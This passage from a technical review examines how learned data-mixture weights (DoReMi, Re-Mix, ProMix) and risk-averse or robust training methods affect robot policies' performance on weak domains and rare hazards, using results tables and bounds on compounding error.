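3. A much larger main model trains in the ordinary way on data sampled at the proxy's average weights.

The proxy's objective uses excess loss, which is its loss on a domain minus the reference model's loss on the same domain:

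$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g \Delta_g(\theta), \qquad \Delta_g(\theta) = L_g(\theta) - L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

The weights follow the exponentiated-gradient rule described earlier, with excess loss in place of loss. Subtracting the reference model's loss keeps weight away from domains whose loss no model can lower. For example, a page of random serial numbers has a high loss under both models, so its excess loss is close to zero. An easy domain also has little excess loss, because both models do well on it. The gains were smaller when Xie and colleagues used only the proxy's loss or only the negated reference loss.

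Xie and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, a text collection with 22 domains. They used models with 280 million parameters to find the weights for a main model with 8 billion, which took 8% as much computation as training the main model. The learned weights raised average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the Pile's default weights. The main model also had a lower loss on all 22 domains, including the 13 whose weight had fallen. They suggest that the easiest and hardest domains need few examples, and that training on the other domains helps with these too.

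The weight on Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, rose from 11% of the mixture to 61%, while the weight on scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. With a proxy model of 1 billion parameters, a different web collection gained the most. A learned weight depends partly on the model that produced it, so it is a poor measure of a domain's importance.

Xie and colleagues discard the proxy because it is often a poor model. At 1 billion parameters, its average loss across domains was 2.02, compared with 1.87 for a model of the same size trained on the default mixture. A third model of that size, trained in the ordinary way using the proxy's domain weights, reached 1.83.

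Discarding the proxy also means that the main model minimises an average loss with fixed group weights, rather than the worst-group loss directly. For a neural network, there may be no fixed weights that give the lowest worst-group loss, so an experiment is needed to check whether the worst domain improves.

### Adapting the recipe to robot actions

Hejna and colleagues found that applying DoReMi directly to robot data works badly, because losses from different robots are hard to compare and robot datasets are small enough for a network to memorise. Re-Mix addresses these problems in four stages.

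The first stage puts the actions of every domain on a common scale. If a policy misjudges a movement by 2 inches, the squared error is 4 when the dataset records inches but about 0.0026 when it records metres. Group DRO would treat the error in the dataset recorded in inches as about 1,550 times worse, although the physical error is the same. Re-Mix uses Gaussian normalisation, which subtracts each domain's mean action and divides by its standard deviation, so that every domain has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The common alternative, bounds normalisation, rescales each domain to lie between −1 and 1, so a few extreme movements can squeeze the ordinary ones into a narrow band, where even bad predictions have a small loss.

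Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues report in *ReMix*, the conference version of the paper, that this choice can reverse the weights. They built two domains from Bridge V2, a dataset of about 50,000 demonstrations on a small WidowX arm. They kept the real actions in one domain and replaced those in the other with random numbers, which no policy can learn to predict.

| Normalisation of the real actions | Weight on random actions | Weight on real actions |
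|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 0.943 | 0.057 |
| Gaussian | 0.158 | 0.842 |

With bounds normalisation, 94% of the weight went to useless data with random actions. Gaussian normalisation put the real actions on the same scale as the noise, and most of the weight moved to the real ones. The paper describes this test as using plain group DRO, without a reference model. That is puzzling, because random actions should still have the higher loss on a common scale and so attract the weight. The Gaussian result is closer to what excess loss would produce. Whether or not the test used a reference model, it shows that the units of the loss can strongly affect the weights.

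Re-Mix then divides each dimension of the action into bins, and the model predicts a probability for each bin. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct bin. This limits the effect of extreme actions. If the model predicts a usual action near 0 and a faulty recording contains a 100, the squared error is about 10,000. With bins, a model that gave the correct bin a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. Bins also suit situations with more than one good action. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model trained with squared error predicts the middle, but a model with bins can give each side a probability of 50%.

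However, an emergency stop is also an extreme action, so binning would reduce the influence of both emergency stops and recording faults on the weights. The bins apply only to the weight search. The final policies use a diffusion model, which produces continuous actions by refining random noise step by step.

The second stage trains the reference model, sampling each domain in proportion to its size. If the reference model fitted every demonstration almost perfectly, its loss would be near zero, and excess loss would nearly equal ordinary loss. Hejna and colleagues therefore compare training loss with loss on held-out demonstrations and keep the last saved version that has not overfitted any domain. When they used a version from 50,000 steps later, the final policies' performance fell by more than 15% on average.

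The third stage trains a new model with group DRO on excess loss, for as many steps as the reference model. The fourth stage averages the domain weights over that whole run and uses the averages to train the final policy.

### Re-Mix on real robots

Hejna and colleagues applied Re-Mix to 11 of the datasets behind RT-X, with about 350,000 demonstrations in total, and treated each dataset as a domain. They compared Re-Mix's weights with the experts' weights and with what they call uniform sampling, which gives every recorded frame the same chance of selection and so gives larger datasets more weight.

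They then tested the policies on their own WidowX and Franka arms. Policies trained only on the pooled data failed on these arms, so they also trained every policy on 25 demonstrations of each of three local tasks. These demonstrations made up 5% of the training mixture. The test tasks differed from the local training tasks in their objects, starting positions or movements. The table gives successes out of ten trials.

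| Task | Uniform | Expert weights | Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot to rack | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Fork to rack | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar cup | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Cube to plate | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Flip bowl | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Pen in cup | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average success | 42% | 48% | 80% |

Re-Mix's average success rate is 38 percentage points above uniform sampling and 32 above the experts' weights. With ten trials per task, the rate for each task is very uncertain, but the overall difference between 48 successes in 60 trials with Re-Mix and 25 with uniform sampling is large. The lowest success rate on any task also rose, from 10% with uniform sampling to 60% with Re-Mix. These tasks are not the domains that Re-Mix weighted, so the result shows more about generalisation to new tasks than about protecting the worst training domain.

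Re-Mix brought no notable gain on the full Bridge dataset. Hejna and colleagues divided the dataset into 32 domains by scene and tested two tasks, with ten trials of each. Uniform sampling succeeded in 9 trials on the first task and 8 on the second, while Re-Mix succeeded in 10 and 7, so both had 17 successes in 20. They think the model could fit every scene well whatever the weights, which agrees with the earlier theory about networks that fit all their training data. Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how varied the datasets are and on the training budget.

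The results changed when Hejna and colleagues kept only a quarter of the data and used the weights to choose what to discard. On Bridge, average success over four tasks was 90% with Re-Mix and 50% with uniform sampling. On the RT-X datasets, it was 80% with Re-Mix, 38% with uniform sampling and 33% with the experts' weights. Here the weights determine which demonstrations the policy trains on, as well as how often. Discarding data saves computation, but if a hazard appears only in a domain with a low weight, most examples of it would be lost.

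The learned weights for the full RT-X mixture do not favour small datasets as such:

| Dataset | Uniform | Re-Mix | Explanation suggested by Hejna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuka | 24.9% | 12.1% | A robot collected it autonomously, so the actions may be of lower quality |
| Jaco | 0.81% | 0.39% | It has only three possible actions, so it is easy to fit |
| Cable Routing | 0.43% | 0.20% | It has no gripper actions, so it is easy to fit |
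| Toto | 3.42% | 16.3% | Its unusual distribution of actions may make it harder to fit |

Toto includes pouring motions, which may have helped with flipping the bowl. But Hejna and colleagues list its higher weight among the method's limitations, because an unusual distribution of actions is not in itself a good reason to train more on a dataset. Re-Mix halved the weights of two tiny datasets, Jaco and Cable Routing, which is just as relevant to a developer worried about rare failures.

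In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) also used Re-Mix to help select the ratio of whole demonstrations to shorter, relabelled pieces of them.

### ProMix's smaller search

Re-Mix trains on the full data twice before training the final policy, which takes a long time for large models. *ProMix* instead searches with small models, as DoReMi did. Its reference and proxy models each have about 15 million trainable parameters, and the search takes 11 hours on a graphics processor. By the paper's estimate, a Re-Mix search with full-sized models takes 16 hours for a policy with 50 million parameters and 192 hours for one with 7 billion.

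The dataset contains about 9,500 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, divided into seven domains that each pair a robot with a task. The largest domain, table wiping, has 4,786 episodes, and the smallest, cup stacking, has 368. The reference model trains for 100,000 steps with equal weight on every domain. The proxy model then trains for another 100,000 steps, using 128 examples from every domain at each step, so even cup stacking gets a new estimate of its excess loss each time. The final domain weights are the average over the last 10,000 steps.

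The researchers tested the policies on physical robots on 15 tasks held out from training, with 20 trials of each. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for the policies with 50 million parameters. Uniform mixing here means equal weight for every domain, unlike in Re-Mix.

| Mixture | Average of seven domains | Peg insertion | Worst domain |
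|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 64.1 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Uniform | 68.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| Expert weights | 70.3 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Re-Mix (reimplemented) | 74.8 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| ProMix | 76.2 | 72.3 | 68.5 |

Compared with uniform mixing, ProMix raised the average success rate by 7.8 percentage points and the worst-domain rate by 17.1 points. The researchers treat its average as comparable to Re-Mix's, with the advantage that ProMix's search needs less compute. They also reused the weights for other models. Across final policies with 15 million, 50 million and 7 billion parameters, average success was 7.3% to 11.4% higher in relative terms than with uniform mixing.

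Peg insertion, the worst domain under uniform mixing, improved by 20.9 points and was no longer the worst under ProMix. The worst was then either table wiping or mug manipulation, for which the paper gives no separate results. Their combined average, calculated from the paper's other figures, fell from about 80.5% under uniform mixing to about 74.9% under ProMix, so ProMix improved the weaker domains partly by doing worse on these two. The same calculation for Re-Mix gives about 80.2%, almost no loss.

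A trial counted as a success if the robot finished within 30 seconds without hitting anything or exceeding its joint limits. Slow attempts and collisions both counted as failures, so the success rates do not show whether ProMix made collisions rarer.

### Noisy domains and weight collapse

*ProMix* explains its use of excess loss with an example of two domains. In domain A, the demonstrations are so noisy that no policy can get its loss below 0.90, and both the reference and proxy models already have that loss. In domain B, which is learnable, the reference model's loss is 0.50 and the proxy's is 0.60, while a loss of 0.20 is attainable.

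Suppose domain A has a loss of 0.90 that cannot be reduced, and domain B has a loss of 0.60 that could fall to 0.50. Plain group DRO moves all the weight to A because its loss is higher, even though no further progress is possible there. Training on excess loss, the current loss minus the lowest achievable loss, moves the weight to B, because the excess is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 for A and 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 for B.

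Moving all the weight to B would leave none for A. Even a small difference in excess loss builds up over many updates. With ProMix's step size of 0.01, a steady difference of 0.10 multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by about 1.001 at each step, so after 10,000 steps B would have about 22,000 times as much weight as A. This concentration of weight on one or a few domains is called weight collapse.

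ProMix counters it by adding an entropy term to the quantity that the weights maximise:

$$\max_{q}\ \left[\sum_g q_g \Delta_g + \lambda H(q)\right], \qquad H(q) = -\sum_g q_g \log q_g$$

The entropy *H* is zero when one domain has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal. The user sets λ, which was 0.1 in the experiments. If the excess losses stay fixed, the best weights are proportional to exp(Δ<sub>g</sub>/λ). In the example, this makes B's weight *e* ≈ 2.7 times A's, so B gets 73% and A gets 27%.

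The term also guarantees every domain some weight, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With *N* domains and a difference of *G* between the highest and lowest excess loss, no weight falls below

$$\frac{1}{N}e^{-G/\lambda}$$

With seven domains and λ at 0.1, the minimum is 5.3% when *G* is 0.1 but only about 0.1% when *G* is 0.5.

The researchers tested both parts by removing them one at a time and training a new final policy on the resulting weights:

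| Version | Average success | Worst-domain success | Entropy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% | 1.24 |
| Without the reference model | 72.4% | 54.2% | 0.82 |
| Without the entropy term | 73.8% | 48.7% | 0.31 |
| Uniform mixing | 68.4% | 51.4% | 1.95 |

Without the reference model, the search is group DRO on absolute loss plus the entropy term. Its worst-domain rate was 14.3 points lower than the full method's, even though the search ran for 50% more steps. That rate was 2.8 points above uniform mixing, so using absolute loss removed most of the full method's gain over equal weights.

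Without the entropy term, the worst-domain rate fell to 48.7%, below uniform mixing, so a method meant to protect the worst domain can leave it worse off than no optimisation. The weights would have an entropy of 0.31 if one domain held about 94% of the weight and the other six shared the rest equally. Surprisingly, a policy trained on such a mixture still had a higher average than uniform mixing, and *ProMix* does not explain why.

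### When a dangerous condition looks like noise

Excess loss measures how far the proxy is behind the reference model, not how far it could still improve. In the two-domain example, the excess loss on B is zero once the proxy's loss reaches 0.50, although a loss of 0.20 is attainable. For the same reason, training could give little weight from the start to a dangerous condition that the reference model handles badly.

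This is an inference from the formula, and neither Re-Mix nor ProMix tested it. Suppose a developer adds a third domain, driving in night fog. Both models have a loss of 3.0 on it, but a policy trained on enough fog data could reach 1.0. The weights below maximise ProMix's objective at these losses, with λ at 0.1.

| Domain | Reference loss | Proxy loss | Attainable loss | Excess loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
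| Noisy demonstrations | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 21% |
| Learnable task | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 58% |
| Night fog | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 21% |

Fog has by far the highest loss and the most room for improvement, but it gets the same weight as the noise and less than the 33% that equal weighting would give it. The formula doesn't include the attainable loss, so the method cannot distinguish fog from the noise. Plain group DRO would put all the weight on fog, which is right in this case but would be wrong if no policy could get the loss below 3.0.

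Improving on fog could even reduce its weight. If the proxy's loss on fog fell to 2.5 while the reference model's stayed at 3.0, the excess loss would be −0.5. With the other losses unchanged, the optimal weight for fog would drop to about 0.2%, even though its loss would still be the highest of the three. The weight would recover if the loss rose again, which would keep the proxy's loss on fog near the reference model's high loss. DoReMi sets negative excess losses to zero, which avoids this further drop but still treats fog like noise.

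The problem does not arise when the reference model handles the dangerous condition well. If its loss on fog were 1.0 and the proxy's were 3.0, the excess loss would be 2.0 and nearly all the weight would go to fog. The method's value for safety therefore depends on how well the reference model handles dangerous conditions.

There are reasons to expect the opposite for rare conditions. Re-Mix's reference model samples domains in proportion to their size, so a hazard that makes up 0.1% of the data gets 0.1% of the training. Early stopping could make this worse. The reference model must not have overfitted any domain, so a tiny domain that the network memorises quickly could force the choice of a very early version, which has not yet learned the harder domains. ProMix reduces the undersampling by giving every domain equal weight when training its reference model. But according to the paper,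 the reference model has to be competent on every domain, and the entropy term only partly compensates if it is not.

Repeating the search might not help either. Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi several times on another text collection, each time training a new reference model on the weights from the previous round. Between the first and second rounds, the weight on news fell from 10% to 2% and the weight on forums from 16% to 4%. These drops did no harm on general language tasks. But if a hazard lost weight in the first round, the next reference model would be trained on less of it and would probably have a higher loss on it, which would lower the hazard's excess loss again.

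A developer can check whether a domain is noisy or underweighted by training a small model with much more weight on it. If the loss on held-out examples falls well below the reference model's, the domain is learnable, and the lower loss is a better baseline. The check is reliable only with enough held-out examples of the hazard. A simpler safeguard is to give every domain that contains a known hazard a fixed minimum weight, whatever its excess loss.

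*CausalMix* (2026), a paper on language-model data, compares DoReMi with several later methods. One of them, RegMix, does not use a reference model. It trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from the mixture, and picks the mixture with the best predicted performance. A robotics team could use held-out loss on a hazard as the performance to predict, so the choice of mixture would not depend on how well a reference model had learned that hazard. The team would need many training runs instead of two, and enough examples of the hazard to measure the loss.

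### Robots and tasks compared with operating conditions

The domains in Re-Mix and ProMix are robots, scenes and tasks, and neither study measured performance on rare hazards. ProMix's smallest domain still makes up 3.9% of its episodes, and peg insertion, where the policy improved most, is more difficult than dangerous. The results are good evidence that learned weights can help a policy with its weaker tasks, but they do not show how the weights would affect performance under a condition found in one episode out of 10,000.

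Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, came closer to testing operating conditions. They grouped demonstrations by which factor varied, such as lighting, camera position, table texture or distracting objects. Then they used Re-Mix's weights to decide which new demonstrations to collect, and compared the result with three other strategies:

- "Equal" collects the same number of demonstrations for each factor.
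- "Greedy" puts the whole budget into the factor on which the current policy succeeds least often.
- Their own method trains policies on varying amounts of data for each factor, fits a curve to their success rates, and collects data where the curve predicts the most improvement.

The table gives average success over five simulated tasks, in percent.

| New demonstrations | Re-Mix | Equal | Greedy | Zha and colleagues' method |
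|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45.0 | 48.1 | 50.8 | 54.9 |
| 100 | 47.2 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 66.9 |

Re-Mix did worse than dividing the budget equally. In one task, its success rate fell from 61.9% with 20 new demonstrations to 28.7% with 100. On a real robot arm, its weights were nearly equal in two towel-folding tasks. In a third task, putting a computer mouse in a drawer, they were too low for lighting and table texture, the two factors for which new data helped most.

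The comparison is somewhat unfair to Re-Mix, which is meant to weight existing data. A high weight means that the proxy does worse than the reference model on demonstrations already collected, which may have little to do with how much new demonstrations would help. Gao and colleagues make the related point that weights cannot make up for behaviour missing from the data.

The other strategies also used information that Re-Mix lacked. Both Greedy and the method from Zha and colleagues used success counts from running the policy, while Re-Mix used only prediction losses on recorded demonstrations.

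## From prediction loss to physical failure

Re-Mix and ProMix set their weights using prediction losses on recorded demonstrations, where each observation depends on the demonstrator's earlier actions. When the policy controls the robot, its own actions, including its mistakes, affect what it observes next. A low loss in every group therefore does not show how far a mistake will take the robot from the states in its training data, or how much damage the robot will do there.

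### How small errors add up

Suppose a delivery robot learned from people who steered it down the middle of a corridor. If it drifts 20 cm to the left, its camera shows a view that appears in none of the demonstrations. Its next action may be worse, and the drift may grow, a problem roboticists call compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Let *T* be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's average probability of a wrong action in the states the demonstrator visits. The probability that the policy makes a first mistake at some point in the task is at most *T*ε. After that mistake it may be in unfamiliar states, and the worst case is a cost of 1 on every later step, or at most *T* in total. Multiplying the two gives

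$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^\star) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost, π is the learned policy and π\* is the demonstrator's. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, because on some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically.

For example, let ε be 0.001. The table gives the expected number of bad steps if a mistake affects only the step where it occurs, if the robot needs five steps to recover, and if it never recovers.

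| Steps in the task | One bad step per mistake | Five bad steps per mistake | No recovery | Bound *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 70.5 | 160 |

Without recovery, doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of bad steps by nearly four.

This can cause group DRO to prioritise the wrong group. Suppose one group contains 100-step tasks with an error rate of 0.002 per step, and another contains 400-step tasks with a rate of 0.001. Group DRO gives more weight to the short tasks because their prediction loss is higher. But the policy makes at least one mistake in 33% of the long tasks and only 18% of the short ones. If no mistake is recoverable, the long tasks fail more often.

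### When the growth is milder, and when it is worse

The extra cost grows more slowly when the robot can recover. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most *uT*ε, if ε is the error rate in the states the policy itself visits. *u* is small for a car that has drifted slightly within its lane, but may be as large as *T* for a robot that has dropped a glass.

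Demonstrations alone do not give the error rate in those states, so Ross and colleagues propose collecting more data with an algorithm called DAgger. The policy controls the robot for part or all of a run, an expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches, and the engineers add these state-action pairs to the data and retrain the policy. For a dangerous condition, the engineers must either let an imperfect policy operate near the hazard or simulate the hazard.

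Quadratic growth can be avoided even without such data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study behaviour cloning with the same kind of logarithmic loss as Re-Mix's weight search. They prove that the imitator's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only linearly with the task's length if the expert is deterministic, the same policy acts at every step, and the set of policies considered includes the expert's. If the total reward also has a fixed range whatever the task's length, the shortfall does not grow with length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

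*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or joint torques, the error in operation can exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. The proof uses two possible versions of a robot's physics, each with its own expert. The demonstrations are too few to show which version is real, and each expert's behaviour would destabilise the robot if the other version were real. A smooth policy that imitates the demonstrations well must therefore destabilise the robot in one of the two versions.

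The result covers any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and produces either a smooth, deterministic policy or a policy that adds the same random noise in every state. Group DRO is such an algorithm, so reweighting the groups cannot remove the problem. However, the result describes a worst case, and the walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions.

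A different kind of policy or different data can help. On a simulated system built to be hard, Simchowitz and colleagues found that behaviour cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, the type that Re-Mix trains, did better, and action chunking, which means committing to four or eight actions at a time, helped further. They also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out and the expert keeps the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops chunking and more varied demonstrations as remedies, on the grounds that no change to the learning procedure is enough.

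### The same error with different consequences

Ross and colleagues distinguish the loss that training minimises from the task's true cost function, which engineers may not know. One group can have a higher training loss than another but a lower task cost.

Suppose a kitchen robot's hand is either exactly where it should be or 5 cm off, which gives a squared error of 25 cm². In one group of data nobody is near the robot, and in the other a person is within reach. In both groups, one error in 100 does damage. The hand spills a cup in the first group, which we score as a harm of 1, and strikes the person in the second, which we score as 1,000.

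| | Nobody near | Person within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a 5 cm error | 4% | 1% |
| Prediction loss | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Cost of each damaging error | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm per 1,000 steps | 0.4 | 100 |

The first group has four times the second's prediction loss but 1/250 of its expected harm. The second would still account for most of the harm in operation if a person were within reach more than about 0.4% of the time.

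Group DRO puts its weight on the first group. If this lowers that group's loss from 1.00 to 0.50 and raises the other group's to 0.30, the worst-group loss halves. But the expected harm with a person in reach rises from 100 to 120 per 1,000 steps, while the expected harm from spilled cups falls by 0.2.

Engineers could multiply each group's loss by a severity score, which would give weighted losses of 1 and 250 here and move the weight to the second group. But someone would have to choose the scores, and one score for a whole group is crude, because squared error is the same whether the hand is 5 cm too close to the person or 5 cm too far away. The scores also would not address compounding error, since the losses would still come from demonstrated states.

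### Training on the worst simulated robots

A simulator can run the policy from start to finish and measure the outcome directly. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, use this to train policies for robots whose physical properties are uncertain. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and adjusts to earn more reward, without demonstrations. Each round of training has four steps:

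1. Draw 240 sets of physical properties, such as torso mass and ground friction, from a chosen distribution.
2. Run the current policy once on each of the 240 simulated robots, for up to 1,000 steps, and add up the rewards of each run.
3. Keep the fraction ε of runs with the lowest totals, which is 24 runs if ε is 10%.
4. Update the policy using only those runs.

This approximately maximises the CVaR of the total reward, here the average over the worst fraction ε of robots. (This ε is unrelated to the error rate above.) As with other uses of CVaR, nobody has to label the difficult cases. The first 100 rounds use every run, because training on only the worst runs from the start was unstable. A policy trained only on failures is unlikely to learn which actions succeed.

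The main test used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in two dimensions. It earns reward for forward speed and for each time step it stays upright, and a fall ends the run. Policies trained on a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. A policy trained with EPOpt on varied torso masses worked across the whole range tested, from 3 to 9.

In a larger test, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied mass, friction, joint damping and inertia together, then measured total reward over a grid of values for these properties.

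| Training | Mean | Median | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot with average properties | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 | 352 |
| Varied robots, all runs | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 50% of runs | 3,122 | 3,430 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 3,362 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

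Varying the robots nearly doubled the mean, whether the policy trained on all runs or the worst 10%. Training on the worst 10% instead of all runs more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%, but the 5th percentile improved much less. A total of about 2,500 corresponds to hopping forward for the whole run without falling. More than a quarter of the tests fell short of that when the policy trained on all runs, compared with between 5% and 10% when it trained on the worst 10%.

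Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with the torso mass fixed at 6, varying only the other three properties, and then tested it on other masses. The policy worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had also varied mass. This is some evidence that training on the worst simulated robots helps with changes left out of training, at least when they resemble the changes that were included.

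If the real robot is very different from anything in the chosen distribution, a few runs on it can be used to correct the distribution. In one test, five runs were enough to find a policy that kept the robot upright, while reinforcement learning from scratch needed more than 20,000. The "real" robot in that test was also simulated, as in all the EPOpt experiments.

The total reward reflects compounding error, because a robot that drifts until it falls loses all later reward. It reflects the severity of a fall only if the designers include severity in the reward function, and the hopper loses the same reward wherever it lands.

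### Risk-averse training for a four-legged robot

Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, make the reward reflect some of the severity of a failure. When the robot tilts too far, or a joint moves too fast or exerts too much force, the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving a large penalty at each step. The penalty for a sideways roll of more than 1 radian is 100, while following the commanded speed earns at most 5. The expected penalty for such a roll is only 0.01 per step, so it barely changes the average outcome.

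Standard reinforcement learning predicts the average future reward from each state. Shi and colleagues train a network to predict the whole distribution, then train the policy to maximise the average over its worse half, which is CVaR at 50%. They argue that the rare penalties mainly affect this half. But CVaR at 50% can count a penalty at most twice as heavily as the full average does, so the penalties alone seem unlikely to explain the results. Ordinary bad outcomes, such as stumbling on rough ground or after a push, may matter more.

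In simulation, the robot carried a container with a 2 kg ball rolling about in it while the testers pushed it at intervals. On flat ground, the risk-averse policy stayed up for 95% of the full run on average, and the best of three other methods managed 22%. On rough ground, the figures were 30% and 19%. The robot also had to walk off a platform without falling:

| Training | Landed from 0.40 m | Landed from 0.45 m |
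|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.4% | 13.9% |
| Wider range of simulated conditions | 20.6% | 14.3% |
| RMA, which learns to estimate the conditions | 43.5% | 21.4% |
| Risk-averse | 92.7% | 30.5% |

Another 5 cm of height cut the risk-averse policy's success rate by two-thirds. Testing it only at 0.40 m would have made it look much safer than it was.

Shi and colleagues also ran the policy on a real 21 kg Aliengo robot, which regained its balance after pushes and a missed step. They show these trials in photographs and video but report no success rates.

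A policy that is always cautious may do poorly in easy conditions. Shi and colleagues therefore add a controller that switches to an ordinary policy when the predicted outcomes are close together and back to the cautious one when they spread out. On a simulated track with easy and hard stretches, switching earned more reward than any single policy, in bad runs as well as good ones. The robot in these experiments has no camera, so it can respond to a hazard only after the hazard has affected its body.

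### A poor choice of simulated conditions

Training on simulated robots depends on the range of conditions the designers choose. In the ball-carrying test on flat ground without pushes, the policy trained on a wider range stayed up for 23% of the run, compared with 54% for the standard policy.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found a clearer case with the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained one policy with friction varied from 0.1 to 0.9 times its usual value and torso mass from 0.5 to 1.5 times. Over that range, it earned an average reward of 3,864, while a policy trained without variation earned 5,659.

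The policy had learned to run well on very slippery ground and did much worse where there was more grip. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range to 0.5–1.5, training on varied conditions produced the most robust policy of those they compared. Such training also helped two other simulated robots, so the problem lay in the original friction range.

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that averaging over conditions let the policy do worse in some to do better in others. They mention EPOpt's focus on the worst fraction as a possible remedy but did not test it. Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy trained without variation had a higher average over the same range. They accept that the training algorithm probably had difficulty too. EPOpt might have the same difficulty, since most of its updates would come from the hardest conditions.

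Their own method trains several adversaries, networks that add disturbances to the robot's actions to lower its reward. Each run uses one at random. With a single adversary, a robot can learn to lean into a wind that always comes from the north and then fall over when the wind stops. With five adversaries, the half-cheetah received a reward of 6,323 over the same range of friction and mass, compared with 5,593 with one. However, the adversaries can act only through the robot's motors, so they cannot imitate many physical changes.

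### Adding a controller with guarantees

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on how far a robot can stray by combining a learned policy with a conventional controller in a system called DRIP. Simulated tests do not give such a limit.

The first part learns from demonstrations with a method called TaSIL. TaSIL trains the policy to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change when the state changes slightly, so the policy responds more like the expert when it is a little off course. Its loss uses the largest discrepancy along each demonstration instead of the average.

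The second part, ℒ<sub>1</sub>-DRAC, needs no training. It repeatedly predicts the robot's motion from a model, compares the prediction with the actual motion, and adds a correction to the policy's command to counteract the difference. If a gust pushes a drone sideways, for instance, the controller estimates the push and steers against it.

Let *X*<sub>t</sub> be the robot's state at time *t* and *x*\*<sub>t</sub> the state that the expert would have reached in the model. The guarantee is

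$$\max_{t}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|X_t - x^\star_t\| \;\le\; \rho_{\text{policy}} + \rho_{\text{disturbance}}$$

The first term covers imperfect imitation. It holds with a probability that the user chooses, and it shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n* with the number of demonstrations *n*. The second covers random disturbances and errors in the model, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

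- The model reproduces the demonstrations accurately, and engineers know how commands affect the robot.
- With the expert in control, runs of the model from different starting points converge at a known exponential rate.
- The unmodelled forces and the noise stay within known limits.
- The expert's and the learned policy's actions change smoothly with the state.

The second assumption keeps errors from compounding, because the expert's behaviour pulls the system back after any small deviation. The third is the weak point for tail failures, because a limit based on ordinary winds does not cover a storm that exceeds it. The proof also has a gap, because it requires the learned policy to keep the model's motion within bounds and TaSIL does not ensure this. Gahlawat and colleagues therefore state the combined result relative to the recorded demonstrations instead of every run the expert might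 have made.

The experiment used a simulated system with four state variables and 20 demonstrations. Over 100 test runs, TaSIL followed the expert well without disturbances but became unstable with them. Adding the second controller kept the deviation bounded.

Staying near the expert is safe only if the expert leaves enough room. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, therefore change the training as well. Their policy learns to match the expert under the worst distribution of states within a distance ρ of each demonstrated state. Since the expert's actions are unknown away from the demonstrations, the method extrapolates them from nearby ones. It also adds a penalty if the robot's next state could cross a safety boundary, based on the CVaR of the crossing under the worst distribution. For a state *z* and a flat boundary *c*·*z* ≤ *d*,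 the penalty applies unless

$$c \cdot z + \frac{\|c\|\,\rho}{\sqrt{\delta/m}} \;\le\; d$$

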